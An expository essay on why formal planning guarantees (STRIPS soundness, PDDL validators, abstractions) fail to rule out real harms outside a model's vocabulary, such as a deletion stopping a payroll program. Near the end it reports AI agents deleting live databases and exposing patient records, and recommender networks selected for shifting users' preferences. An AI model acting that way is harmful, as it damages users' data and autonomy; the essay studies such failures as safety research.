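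A guarantee about the model is still useful, because unverified plan checkers make mistakes about the model too. VAL, a widely used plan validator, treated some different facts as the same. If an action required P to hold of the objects OA and OB, VAL would accept a state in which P held only of O and AOB. (Both pairs spell OAOB when run together.) Abdulaziz and Lammich used this to build examples in which VAL accepted an incorrect plan. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. A second validator, INVAL, was written to follow PDDL's semantics closely, but it could run forever on domains with circular type declarations. These bugs had not shown up on the benchmark problems from planning competitions.

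The formal definitions are also short enough to read. The rule for applying an action takes 3 lines in Isabelle, compared with 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL. Abdulaziz and Lammich caution that these counts are only a rough guide, because the validators support different features. Someone who doubts the checker can compare those 3 lines with the rule that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971. But to compare an operator with the delete command it models, someone must first find out what the command does.

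The checker can certify the plan for the two-file disk. The part of PDDL that it supports has no constraints on intermediate states, but it allows "not" and "or" in goals. The author can therefore put the invariant into the goal, with one condition for each file. This checks the invariant only at the end, which is enough in this domain. For copy(b), delete(a), delete(b), the checker would correctly report that the plan is valid. Whether b survives depends on premises of Lifschitz's general theorem that the checker cannot examine.

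### Four ways to lose a file

In the following cases, the planner receives the same model and initial description and returns the same plan. The guarantee about the model is also the same, and its proof is correct. Only the circumstances on the real disk differ. The table lists the fluents that are true after each step, with the model's prediction in the top row.

| Circumstances | After copy(b) | After delete(a) | After delete(b) | Files lost |
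|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model predicts | exists(a), exists(b), copied(a), copied(b) | exists(b), copied(a), copied(b) | copied(a), copied(b) | none |
| The copy folder mirrors deletions | exists(a), exists(b), copied(a), copied(b) | exists(b), copied(b) | none | a at step 2, b at step 3 |
| The backup disk is full | exists(a), exists(b), copied(a) | exists(b), copied(a) | copied(a) | b at step 3 |
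| Another user removes the copy of b after step 2 | exists(a), exists(b), copied(a), copied(b) | exists(b), copied(a), copied(b), until the user acts | copied(a) | b at step 3 |
| The record that a has a copy is false | exists(a), exists(b), copied(b) | exists(b), copied(b) | copied(b) | a at step 2 |

All four runs meet the goal that neither file exists, so a system that checked only this goal would count them all as successes.

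Suppose a synchronisation program removes a file from the copy folder whenever that file disappears from the disk. The operator delete(f) then omits an effect, because the real command makes copied(f) false as well as exists(f). This violates the condition that every unlisted fluent keeps its value. The first step goes as predicted. The second step removes both a and its copy, so the invariant fails for a. Before the third step, b exists and has a copy, so the preconditions of delete(b) are true on the disk as well as in the model. The command then removes both b and its copy. Checking preconditions before each step would not reveal the problem, because they are all true when checked.

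If the author learns about the synchronisation program and adds copied(f) to the delete list, the planner will find no plan. That is correct, because deleting a file on this disk always loses it.

Some missing effects are easier to spot than this one. *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, by Foo, Peppas and Zhang, considers an operator that moves block d from block f to the table. If someone adds the new facts but forgets to delete the old one, the model has d both on the table and on f, and f is clear even though d is on it. The paper derives a method from such contradictions. Facts that an operator adds probably cannot coexist with the facts it deletes, so each such combination is a candidate for a general constraint, and these constraints can help complete a partial description of an operator. The method finds no such combinations in the file domain, because copy(f) only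 adds a fact and delete(f) only removes one. The predicted final state isn't suspicious either, since two deleted files with two surviving copies is the intended result.

Foo and colleagues regard STRIPS as particularly suitable for domains where people know all the ramifications of actions. For this disk, that would include knowing the synchronisation program's settings, which somebody could change after the author had finished the model.

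**The full backup disk.** The operator copy(b) lacks the precondition that the backup disk has room for b. The command finishes without an error message, so the action is possible by Lifschitz's definition. But the operator is unsound, because copied(b) is on its add list and remains false. The invariant still holds after this step, since b is on the disk, and after the second step, since a has been copied. It fails at the third step even though delete(b) is sound, because that soundness covers only states in which b has a copy, and here b has none.

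Two disks can agree on all four fluents but differ in free space, so the same copy command can succeed on one and fail on the other. In the Isabelle formalisation, a state contains only the truth values of the model's facts, and an action gives at most one result for each state, so no action over these four fluents could represent this command. The modeller would first have to add a fluent for free space. Copying a file uses up space, so copy(f) would then need an effect on the new fluent to be sound.

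This time every operator is sound and the initial description is true, but b is still lost. After the second step, another user removes the copy of b from the backup disk. The invariant still holds, since b itself is on the disk, but the description no longer matches the files. The system then runs delete(b), whose preconditions hold in the model but not on the disk.

Both of Lifschitz's explicit premises are true in this case, and so is his theorem. Its conclusion is about the state that results when each action starts in the state the previous one produced. The Isabelle version defines execution this way, passing the result of each action directly to the next. On the disk, however, an event that belongs to no operator occurred partway through the sequence. Applying the theorem to a real disk therefore requires the assumption that nothing except the plan's actions changes the fluents while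 the plan is running.

The timing of the removal also matters. If the other user had removed the copy of a after the second step, a would have been lost without any further action by the system. The same can happen the day after the plan ends, when each file survives only as a single copy and the guarantee no longer applies.

The full backup disk and the other user lead to the same final state, in which only a has a copy. Someone who inspected the disk afterwards would know from the theorem that some assumption was false, since the result differs from the prediction, but they could not tell from the files which one.

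Suppose the fact copied(a) came from an old backup log, and someone has since erased that backup. The operators are sound and nobody interferes, but the initial description is false. The real disk still satisfies the invariant at the start because both files exist. The first step copies b as intended. The second deletes a, which has no copy, and this violates the invariant. The third works as intended and leaves a copy of b. As with delete(b) on the full backup disk, a sound operator is not guaranteed to preserve the invariant when its preconditions are true only in the model.

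The opposite mistake would have done no harm. If the log had omitted a real copy of a, the closed-world assumption would have made copied(a) false, and the planner would have started by copying a again. Lifschitz's premise rules out both mistakes because it requires the whole description to be true, but only a false record of a copy puts the files at risk. A plan that began with copy(a) would have saved both files whether or not the log was right. But copied(a) is already true in the model, so a planner looking for the shortest plan would leave out the extra copy as unnecessary.

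## What follows when the model has no word for what changes?

In each of the four ways to lose a file, an assumption behind the guarantee was false of the real disk. Suppose instead that the files behave as the model predicts. The backup disk has room, no synchronisation program is running, nobody else touches the copies, and file a has a copy at the start. But a payroll program on the same computer reads its list of employees from a. When delete(a) removes the file, the payroll program stops with an error and the staff are not paid.

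Every premise of Lifschitz's theorem is true here. The initial description is correct, and delete(a) is sound because it makes exists(a) false and leaves the other three fluents unchanged. After the last step, both files are gone from the disk and both have copies, so all four fluents match the model's predictions. The payroll program has also stopped, but the model has no fluent for it, so this effect is outside the vocabulary.

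### Two computers with one description

Four fluents can be true or false in 16 combinations, so the planner distinguishes 16 states. Each state stands for every condition the computer could be in with those four values, whatever else is installed or running. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) likewise define an abstraction as a function that maps many detailed states to one model state. They write γ(s) for the set of detailed states that the function maps to s. In the notation of Lifschitz's theorem, the function is F, and γ(s) is the set of real states w with F(w) = s.

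Now divide the real states into harmed and unharmed ones, by whatever standard somebody cares about. The following proposition holds:

If a plan reaches a model state s and γ(s) contains both a harmed and an unharmed state, no proof in the model's vocabulary rules out the harm.

To prove it, take a harmed state h and an unharmed state u with F(h) = F(u) = s. A formula in the vocabulary combines fluents with "not", "and", "or" and "for all named objects", so its truth depends only on which fluents are true. The same fluents are true in h and u, so every formula has the same truth value in both. Anything a proof establishes about s is therefore also true of h, so the proof cannot rule out the harm.

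The payroll case answers the objections that the plan might never produce h and that a proof could use more than the final description, such as the order of events or the soundness of the operators. Take two computers with the same files and the same copies. On one, the payroll program reads file a. On the other, it gets its list from a database elsewhere. The plan produces the same four descriptions in the same order on both, and every operator is sound on both. Any statement about the sequence of descriptions that is true of one run is therefore true of the other, and Lifschitz's premises hold for both, yet the payroll program stops on only one computer. A proof that it keeps running needs a premise that distinguishes the two computers, and such a premise cannot be stated with the four fluents.

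The converse also holds when the vocabulary is finite. If no model state mixes harmed and unharmed cases, an author can write a formula for the harm by describing each harmed model state and joining the descriptions with "or". So a finite vocabulary can express a harm if and only if no model state is mixed.

A safety proof requires less than that, because it only has to show that the plan avoids the mixed and harmed states. If the payroll program stops only when file a disappears, the invariant exists(a) protects the program without any fluent for payroll. But somebody has to know about the payroll program to choose that invariant, and in this problem the invariant conflicts with the goal of removing a.

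An author who learns about the program can add a fluent, runs(payroll). Adding the fluent alone makes delete(a) unsound, because the persistence rule now implies that the payroll program keeps running. The effect that was outside the vocabulary is now an omitted effect, and the author still has to add it to delete(a). After that, if runs(payroll) is part of the invariant, the planner correctly finds no plan.

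A general fluent for harm has the same limitation. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a numerical danger value to the state of a PDDL problem and requires that value to be within a threshold when the plan ends. Numbers in PDDL change only through effects listed in operators. A plan that stops the payroll program would leave the danger value unchanged unless whoever wrote delete(a) had already linked stopping the program to that value.

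Checking facts by measurement does not remove the limitation either. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves a safety theorem that holds for any planner, even one that proposes actions based on hallucinated facts. The robot's software keeps a record that it updates only from physical measurements, and it starts an irreversible action only if the action's preconditions are true. The proof relies on the persistence rule, assuming that every proposition in the model stays unchanged unless it is among the action's listed effects. The theorem would still be true if an irreversible action ruined something for which the model had no proposition.

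Planners that use learned models instead of hand-written operators have the same gap. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that meeting a cost condition inside such a model doesn't prove that the specification expressed every relevant harm.

### When an invariant carries over from an imprecise model

For harms that the vocabulary can express, a model does not have to predict the exact outcome of every action. It can list several possible outcomes, as long as the real one is always on the list. Let T(s, o) be the set of model states that the model allows after operator o in state s. As before, f is the real action behind o. The condition is:

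F(f(w)) ∈ T(F(w), o) for every real state w in which o's preconditions hold

A model whose operators all meet this condition is an over-approximation. A sound operator is the special case where T contains a single state.

Suppose the initial description is true. If the invariant holds in every model state the plan could pass through under any combination of allowed outcomes, and each operator's preconditions hold wherever the plan would apply it, then the invariant holds in the world too. The proof is by induction, like that of Lifschitz's theorem. If the description after some step is among the states the planner checked, then by the condition the next one is too, so the descriptions of the real run never leave that set. The result has the same limits as Lifschitz's theorem.

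Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* illustrates the same argument for computer programs. Each possible execution is a curve, and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. The verifier encloses all the curves in a larger region that a computer can represent. If the region does not touch the forbidden zone, neither does any curve. But if the region leaves out even one curve, that curve may enter the zone. A model of only an action's usual outcome leaves out the curves in which something else happens.

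The model left out the outcome in which copy(b) changes nothing, which is what happens when the backup disk is full. If the model allows both outcomes, the planner can no longer schedule delete(b) after copy(b) without a check. It can still propose a plan that checks the backup disk and deletes b only if the copy is there. If the check is reliable, that plan keeps the invariant whether the disk is full or empty. The plan may fail to reach the goal, but that is a much smaller problem than losing b.

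*Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018) applies the argument to an agent that follows a fixed policy. In its example, the agent pursues a target, and the model merges several locations into one. The agent and the target can be in the same merged location without meeting, so the model allows the target to be caught there or not. If a search finds no run of this looser model in which the policy fails, the policy works in the original model. This conclusion requires the merged states to distinguish the condition under test, which here means keeping "caught" separate from "not caught". For the same reason, the file model cannot support a conclusion about payroll. None of its 16 states records whether the payroll program is running, so allowing more outcomes over the same four fluents does not help.

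Someone has to check whether the condition holds in the world, and engineers who verify physical systems have studied how far measurements can establish this. Their models predict a set of possible measurements at each moment, and they want that set to contain whatever the real system does. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call this property reachset conformance and cite a theorem that it is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system. They add that testing a finite number of samples can show that the property holds for those samples but cannot prove it in general.

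Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out how much a finite number of samples can guarantee. They look for the tightest sets that contain every recorded run. Under some technical assumptions, the expected probability that a new run also stays inside is at least

1 − p / (n + 1)

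where p is the number of parameters they fit and n is the number of recorded runs. With ten parameters, a bound of 99% therefore takes 999 runs.

They tried the method on a car brake on a test bench, using eight braking tests that differed in temperature and in whether the surfaces had been dry, wet or corroded. A model they fitted to six of the tests also enclosed the other two. But they acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests and more variety, because the bound covers only new runs of the same kind as the recorded ones. All eight tests used the same commanded pressure. When engineers change the design, the guarantee lapses until they have taken enough new measurements. The sets also describe only the two outputs that the bench measured, caliper pressure and braking torque. The model has no terms for anything else, so a conforming model could still miss harmful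 dust shed by the brake.

### Models that allow too much

It is easy to write an over-approximation that is too loose to be useful. A model in which any action on the two-file disk can lead to any of the 16 states satisfies the condition on every computer. For each file, three of the four combinations of "exists" and "copied" are acceptable, so 9 of the 16 states satisfy the invariant and 7 violate it. Since every action might lead to one of those 7, the planner cannot prove that any action is safe, even copying b.

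An author who does not know whether a synchronisation program is running could more reasonably let delete(f) either keep the copy or remove it. This model is correct in both cases, but under it no plan that deletes a file is provably safe. If no synchronisation program is running, the planner rejects a plan that would have worked.

Cousot calls such rejections false alarms and explains that automatic program analysis can't avoid them altogether, because the questions it tries to answer are undecidable. Here the cause is a missing fact about the disk, not undecidability, since a planner can easily examine 16 states. The author could remove the alarm by finding out that fact.

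In more complicated environments, finding out the missing facts may be impractical. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, compare an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic with the traditional successes of verification, such as device drivers. A device driver has a well-defined interface with its environment, and an over-approximate model of that environment is usually acceptable. They expect an over-approximate model of traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They also think it may be impossible to define all the variables such a model needs. Undefined variables are the more serious problem for safety, because spurious reports at least alert somebody that the model is poor.

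In an earlier version of their paper, written for a 2015 symposium, Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the effect of looseness with a household robot that has to empty a dishwasher. The robot's model leaves out the exact shapes of the dishes and the path of the arm. A model that allowed for every result of moving the arm would have to include all the ways pieces of broken dishes could end up around the kitchen. In a later position paper, *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, Srivastava considers a robot that moves its hand in a room and might knock over any subset of the movable objects. With 20 objects, a single movement has more than a million possible outcomes.

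Verifiers can sometimes refine a loose model only where it matters. When they find a bad run in the model, they look for a matching run in a more detailed model. If none exists, they add a predicate that rules out the spurious run and try again. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applies this method to neural networks that choose actions in planning problems. In its experiments, no other approach proved policies safe. But the method needs a more detailed model, and it starts from a bad run in the loose one. The file model contains no bad run involving payroll, so this kind of refinement would never add the missing fluent.

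### Dropping a predicate

Srivastava and colleagues suppose that a STRIPS-like language describes some world perfectly, then remove a predicate and ask what the remaining model can predict. People seldom write planning domains by simplifying a complete description, but starting from one allows an exact comparison.

Their running example has a robot gripper, some blocks and two actions. In simplified form, pickup(b, l, d) takes block b from location l, approaching from direction d, which is left or right. If the gripper is empty beforehand, b is in it afterwards. The second action, place(b, l, d), moves b from the gripper to l if b is in the gripper. It also leaves the gripper on side d of l.

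Suppose the author drops the predicate in_gripper. Two rules turn the old operators into new ones:

- Where the dropped predicate was a condition for an effect, the effect becomes optional. The action may produce it or may leave things as they were.
- Where the dropped predicate was itself part of an effect, that part disappears.

In the new model, pickup no longer changes any record of what the gripper is holding, and place may or may not move the block. These rules always over-approximate the possible outcomes, because the model includes the outcome that follows from each value the dropped predicate could have. An invariant that holds for all the model's outcomes therefore holds whatever the predicate's real value is.

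However, the new model also loses precision over sequences of actions. Suppose block b is at l₁, and the robot picks it up and then places it at l₂. In the original world, b is certain to end up at l₂. The new model has to predict the two actions one at a time. After the first, its description does not record that the gripper is holding b, so it must allow for b staying at l₁ when the robot places it. Let [a](s) be the set of model states that an action or sequence of actions a can lead to from the real states in γ(s). If the gripper starts empty, [pickup, place](s) gives one possible location for b, but applying [pickup] and then [place] gives two.

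What place does to b now depends on whether the robot picked b up beforehand, which the model's current state does not record. Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction Markovian if it has no such dependence on history, that is, if predicting one step at a time gives the same result as predicting the whole sequence. Because this abstraction is not Markovian, the model is too cautious. No action in it is guaranteed to move a block, so a planner that requires a guarantee cannot find a plan for moving one.

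An author using plain STRIPS cannot make an effect optional. They would probably write that `place` moves the block, since it usually does. The planner can then find plans again, but `place` is unsound whenever the gripper is empty.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that this trouble cannot arise if the model's author keeps every predicate that serves as a precondition. Preconditions must include the conditions attached to individual effects, since that is where in_gripper appears. In their proof, two real states with the same description agree on every condition that could influence the action. The action therefore adds and deletes the same facts in both, and the resulting states also share a description. So each action has exactly one outcome in the model, and predicting step by step loses nothing.

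They also prove that an abstraction depends on history exactly when some sequence of actions leads to a set of real states from which one of the outcomes the model allows cannot occur. In the example, those are the states in which the gripper is holding b, because placing b from there cannot leave it at l₁.

This result implies that a missing side effect can be harder to notice than a missing precondition. Free space on the backup disk is a precondition of copy(b), so leaving it out makes the command appear erratic, and a tester might suspect a missing fluent. Whether the payroll program is running is only an effect of delete(a) and not a precondition of any file operation, so an author who leaves it out has still kept every precondition. The file model then has one outcome for each action and no dependence on history, and tests of the four fluents would never show anything odd. An abstraction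 can therefore meet all of these conditions for a good planning model and still leave out the fact that somebody cares about.

### Choices that the agent controls

A model may give an action several possible outcomes because the robot cannot control which one occurs, or because the model omits a choice the robot makes. A planner should treat these cases differently. Suppose a model includes in_gripper but not the predicate that tests whether d equals "left" or "right". The rules above then make both positions of the gripper optional. A planner that has to prepare for every outcome cannot guarantee that the gripper will end up on the left, even though the robot can always put it there by choosing d when it carries out the action.

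Srivastava and colleagues distinguish these cases with two terms from hierarchical planning. Nondeterminism is "demonic" when the environment chooses the outcome, so a plan must work for every possible outcome, and "angelic" when the agent can choose, so a plan may rely on the outcome the agent chooses.

| Model | What place(b, l, d) does to the block | Where the gripper ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | moves it to l if it is in the gripper | on side d of l |
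| Without in_gripper | may or may not move it to l (demonic) | on side d of l |
| Without the test on d | moves it to l if it is in the gripper | left or right of l (angelic) |

Their general rule for dropping a predicate combines both kinds. The agent first chooses the action's arguments, and the unknown part of the state then determines the result.

Treating an angelic choice as demonic makes a planner give up on goals it could reach. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a delete command has an option that leaves the copy folder alone. A modeler might reasonably treat whether the copy survives as the agent's choice. But if the action routine never sets the option, the computer's default settings determine what happens to the copy, and a plan that relies on it surviving can lose a file.

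Neither treatment works well when the outcome depends on detailed geometry. In another example from Srivastava and colleagues, placing a block may obstruct the gripper's path to other blocks. If the model treats these obstructions as outside the robot's control, the blocks might obstruct one another in a circle, and no plan can guarantee success. Working out which obstructions the robot could avoid may be infeasible, because it requires calculating the geometry for every combination of block and position. Srivastava and colleagues propose marking such effects as undetermined and leaving them to a more detailed program.

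### The blocks world

Obstruction is also missing from the blocks world, one of the field's standard test domains, in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. Its operator for picking up a block requires only that the gripper is empty and that nothing is on top of the block. A real arm also needs a collision-free path to the block, which the standard vocabulary can't express. A planner can therefore produce a valid plan that no robot arm could carry out, even if no blocks are stacked and the robot's sensors and motors are perfect.

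Srivastava and colleagues say the standard model is correct only in "extremely unusual" situations. The robot would have to be infinitely tall or attached to an infinitely high ceiling, and it would have to lift the blocks by suction or magnetism. Srivastava's position paper adds that an infinitely thin gripper would also work, since it could slip between neighbouring towers. In either case, the table would have to be broad enough to lay out any number of blocks. Srivastava and colleagues remark that, in a sense, research on planning in STRIPS-like languages may never have addressed the true blocks-world problem.

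On an ordinary table, whether the robot can reach a block depends on where it has put the others, but no fluent records this. Two situations with the same description can therefore differ in whether the robot can pick up the next block. Srivastava warns that plans from such models can lead to unintended collisions. If the arm knocks a block off a stack, the blocks-world vocabulary can describe the result, and comparing it with the predicted state would reveal the error. But every fluent may still have its predicted value if the arm breaks a glass standing among the blocks.

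## Does leaving a forbidden act out of the vocabulary prevent the forbidden outcome?

An author may also leave something out of a model on purpose. Suppose the company whose payroll program reads file a forbids anyone to stop that program. The author of the file model can seem to comply by writing nothing. The model then has no operator for stopping the program and no fluent for whether it is running, so no plan to stop it can even be stated. Someone who relies on this omission might be making any of three claims:

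- The plan claim: no plan contains the forbidden act.
- The selection claim: the planner never chooses a plan because it brings about the forbidden outcome.
- The outcome claim: the forbidden outcome never occurs.

The plan claim is true by construction, since a plan can include only operators that someone wrote. The outcome claim does not follow from it. The plan for the two-file disk contains delete(a), which stops the payroll program, and a proof limited to the model's four fluents cannot rule that out. Whether the selection claim is true depends on what "because" means.

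### Choosing a plan for its harm

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for whether an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action. The agent intends the outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want the fire as much as before, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

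A planner chooses a plan using the operators, the initial description, the goal and often a cost for each action, which lets it prefer plans with a lower total cost. The selection claim holds if these inputs would be the same whether or not any plan stopped the payroll program. This requires that no combination of fluents tracks the program. It also requires that the author set the goal, operators and costs without using results that depend on the program stopping, and that nobody use such results to choose among the planner's plans.

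The planner would receive the same inputs on a computer where every alternative plan also stopped the payroll program, so it would rank the plans in the same order as on the real computer. Making the alternatives cause the same harm therefore cannot make a worse plan as good as the chosen one, so the harm was not a reason for the choice.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) expresses a similar condition as a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable influences another. In such a diagram, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's reward. If the goal and costs are fixed, no such path leads through the payroll program.

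### The case for omission

The selection claim rules out a kind of harm that is otherwise hard to prevent. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Their agent evaluates its actions as if the person's position were fixed, so it sees no gain from pushing and takes the long way. A planner whose model listed the short way as closed and had no fluent for the person would also take the long way, because pushing would have no effects in its model.

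This protection is most valuable against harms that rarely happen by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare them to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They call a part of the world "stable" if unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it. An agent with no incentive to influence a stable part of the world is safe.

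A short list of actions can give even stronger protection if each action routine is narrow. Let R be the set of real states that the system can reach from the present one by running its routines in any order and with any arguments. If the payroll program is running in every state in R, the system cannot stop it. This holds regardless of the vocabulary, even if the planner has a bug or its model is wrong.

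The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are language models that call software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) discusses incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The agents could do this because they had tools for irreversible actions, such as executing code and modifying databases. An agent with tools only for reasoning could still deceive its user, but it could not delete a database itself.

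On the two-file disk, however, R includes states in which the payroll program has stopped, because the delete command can produce them. Leaving out a separate command for stopping the program does not remove those states from R.

### Harm from permitted actions

The payroll program is not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because one routine deletion stops it. They consider stability hard to prove, although a single example can disprove it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that side effects are probably negative on average, because they tend to disrupt a status quo that may reflect what people want.

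Several harmless actions can also do damage together. In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a simulated household in which a robot has 17 actions, such as finding an object or pouring from one. These were enough for 450 hazardous tasks. One task, their concrete version of "causing an explosion hazard", is to put eggs in the microwave and turn it on, which requires no action called "explode". In another, the robot cooks a potato on the stove and then waters a houseplant, which is dangerous if it leaves the burner on. That danger comes from a missing step, so banning one of the steps in the plan would not address it.

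Reviewing the actions one at a time would miss such cases. Yin and colleagues' detailed hazardous tasks take about five steps on average, and 17 actions allow about 1.4 million (17⁵) five-step sequences, before counting the choice of objects. The order of actions can matter too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a benchmark with 388 risks in 161 household scenarios that checks whether a robot takes precautions in the right order.

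Most of the instructions in SafeAgentBench openly ask for something hazardous, so the benchmark mainly shows what a short list of actions permits. It provides little evidence about how often a robot would cause harm while doing something innocent. Its 50 longer tasks, like the one with the potato, come closer to measuring this. Nine agent designs, all running on the older model GPT-4, completed between 2% and 28% of these tasks unsafely.

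Yin and colleagues' simulator has no fluent for "wet", so it cannot fully record the result of pouring water. They therefore also had GPT-4 judge the plans.

### When the harmful plan is cheaper

A planner that does not represent a harm can choose harmful plans more often than by chance, because causing harm often saves effort. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise discuss a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. If it takes the direct route, the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Their model has fluents for the oil, so a planner can try to avoid this harm. But if the model recorded only the truck's position, and the direct route took 6 moves while a detour away from the animals took 10, a planner that minimizes moves would choose the direct route.

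| Route | Moves | Animals blocked | Cost in the model | Cost if each blocked animal adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A planner that minimises moves always takes the direct route, which blocks the animals. By Ward and colleagues' test, it does not choose that route for the harm, because the detour would still take 10 moves even if it also blocked the animals. The selection claim is therefore true, even though the harm is certain.

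A lowest-cost plan also leaves out every precaution whose only benefit is to something outside the vocabulary. In Klassen and colleagues' example, the truck can reduce the harm by cleaning a few of the oily cells. In a model without oil, cleaning has a cost but no effect, so removing it from any plan leaves a valid plan that costs less.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness. For example, the content that a user finds most interesting may also be the content that would radicalise them, so a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's views would still show it. They call such cases "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work.

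*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how bad this can get when a system keeps optimising an objective that leaves out features. In the paper's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a fixed objective that depends on only J of them (J < L). The human's utility U and the robot's objective are continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they depend on. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute k also has a minimum value bₖ. The robot eventually raises its objective as high as the constraint allows, or without limit if there is no maximum.

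Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of these attributes further, use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, and score higher.

The second theorem assumes that, for every level u, the feasible states where the human's utility is at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimisation eventually brings the human's utility down to u or below, for any u, however low, provided that the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this loss is guaranteed for every such objective only if the sets are compact.

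One of their examples has four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0. A system that maximises the sum of only two attributes will raise each of them to about 7.07 and reduce the others to 0. Its objective rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the human's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

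*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this work in connection with limiting how strongly a system optimises. Such a limit would help the truck if harmless routes were common. With nine harmless detours and one harmful shortcut, a planner that picked a route at random would block the animals one time in ten. But if most of the adequate routes were harmful and the one an optimising planner would choose was harmless, picking at random would make harm more likely.

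The theorems do not apply directly to the truck, which stops at the factory and has a limited number of sensible routes. They also assume that the robot finds every trade that would raise its objective in the real world. A planner without a fluent for an attribute can exploit only the trades that show up in its operators and costs, though feedback from real results can add more.

### Learning from results

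Suppose a company uses the same planner on many computers. On each one, the planner has to free space by deleting either file a or file c, both of which have copies. The payroll program reads file a. In the planner's model, each deletion takes 5 minutes, so the planner chooses between them at random and stops the payroll program on about half of the computers.

The company then replaces these costs with the measured time for the whole maintenance run. Runs that delete `c` take 15 minutes, because the payroll program is also using the disk. Runs that delete `a` take 5 minutes, because the payroll program has stopped. After the update, the planner always deletes `a`.

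The model still has no fluent for the payroll program, and the planner's calculation uses only costs. But if deleting c were also guaranteed to stop the program, the measured time for deleting c would fall to 5 minutes, making it just as good as deleting a. By Ward and colleagues' test, applied to the planner and the cost updates together, the system therefore chooses to delete a because of the harm it causes. Ward and colleagues allow for both ways of applying the test, since they give one definition of intention relative to the agent's own model and another based on how its behaviour adapts. The two definitions agree only under further assumptions about how well the agent adapts.

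Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this kind of selection in a simulation of article recommendations. Neural networks earn a point whenever a user clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. The simulated users are designed to become more interested in the topics they see. A network that makes its users more predictable will therefore score better later and is more likely to be copied, although it earns no points for changing anyone's preferences.

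When Farquhar and colleagues scored the networks as if the recommendations had not influenced users' preferences, those preferences drifted less, and the networks lost no meaningful accuracy. The preferences still drifted somewhat, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence preferences reduced the harm but did not prevent it, because the preferences were not stable enough.

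Updating the model can also add the missing fluent. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot that forms hypotheses about what its model lacks, plans with them and tests them by acting. This is useful for a robot in an unfamiliar place, but an author who relied on leaving a fluent out could not assume that it would stay out. Once the model has a fluent for the payroll program, a planner can obey a constraint to keep the program running, but it can also plan to stop the program as a step towards its goal.

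Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can also help people. A human who regularly changes the robot's objective can secure steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. But the human in their model observes all the attributes and knows which matter most at each moment, while the company that updated its costs considered only time.

### What a named action can do

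The bound R can be no tighter than the broadest routine on the list allows. For example, an operator run(c) executes whatever command c contains. If an author removes every operator for deleting files or stopping programs but keeps run(c), R may be as large as before. The plan claim is still true, since no plan contains an operator called "delete", but it no longer implies that the system deletes nothing, because the effects of run(c) depend on the text of c.

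Stein draws the same distinction between narrow and general-purpose tools for AI agents. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency can do serious damage, but its risks are clear from its purpose, whereas a tool that operates a web browser can download either a necessary file or malware. Stein examined 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose tool packages were of packages that could change something as well as read it.

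These figures are approximate because they rely on downloads, which show that somebody installed a tool but not what an agent did with it. A language model also sorted the tools into narrow and general-purpose, and human experts agreed with it only 72% of the time. But *TheMCPCompany* (2025) also reports that agents mostly act through a browser, a command line or a Python interpreter, and it tests giving them many task-specific tools instead.

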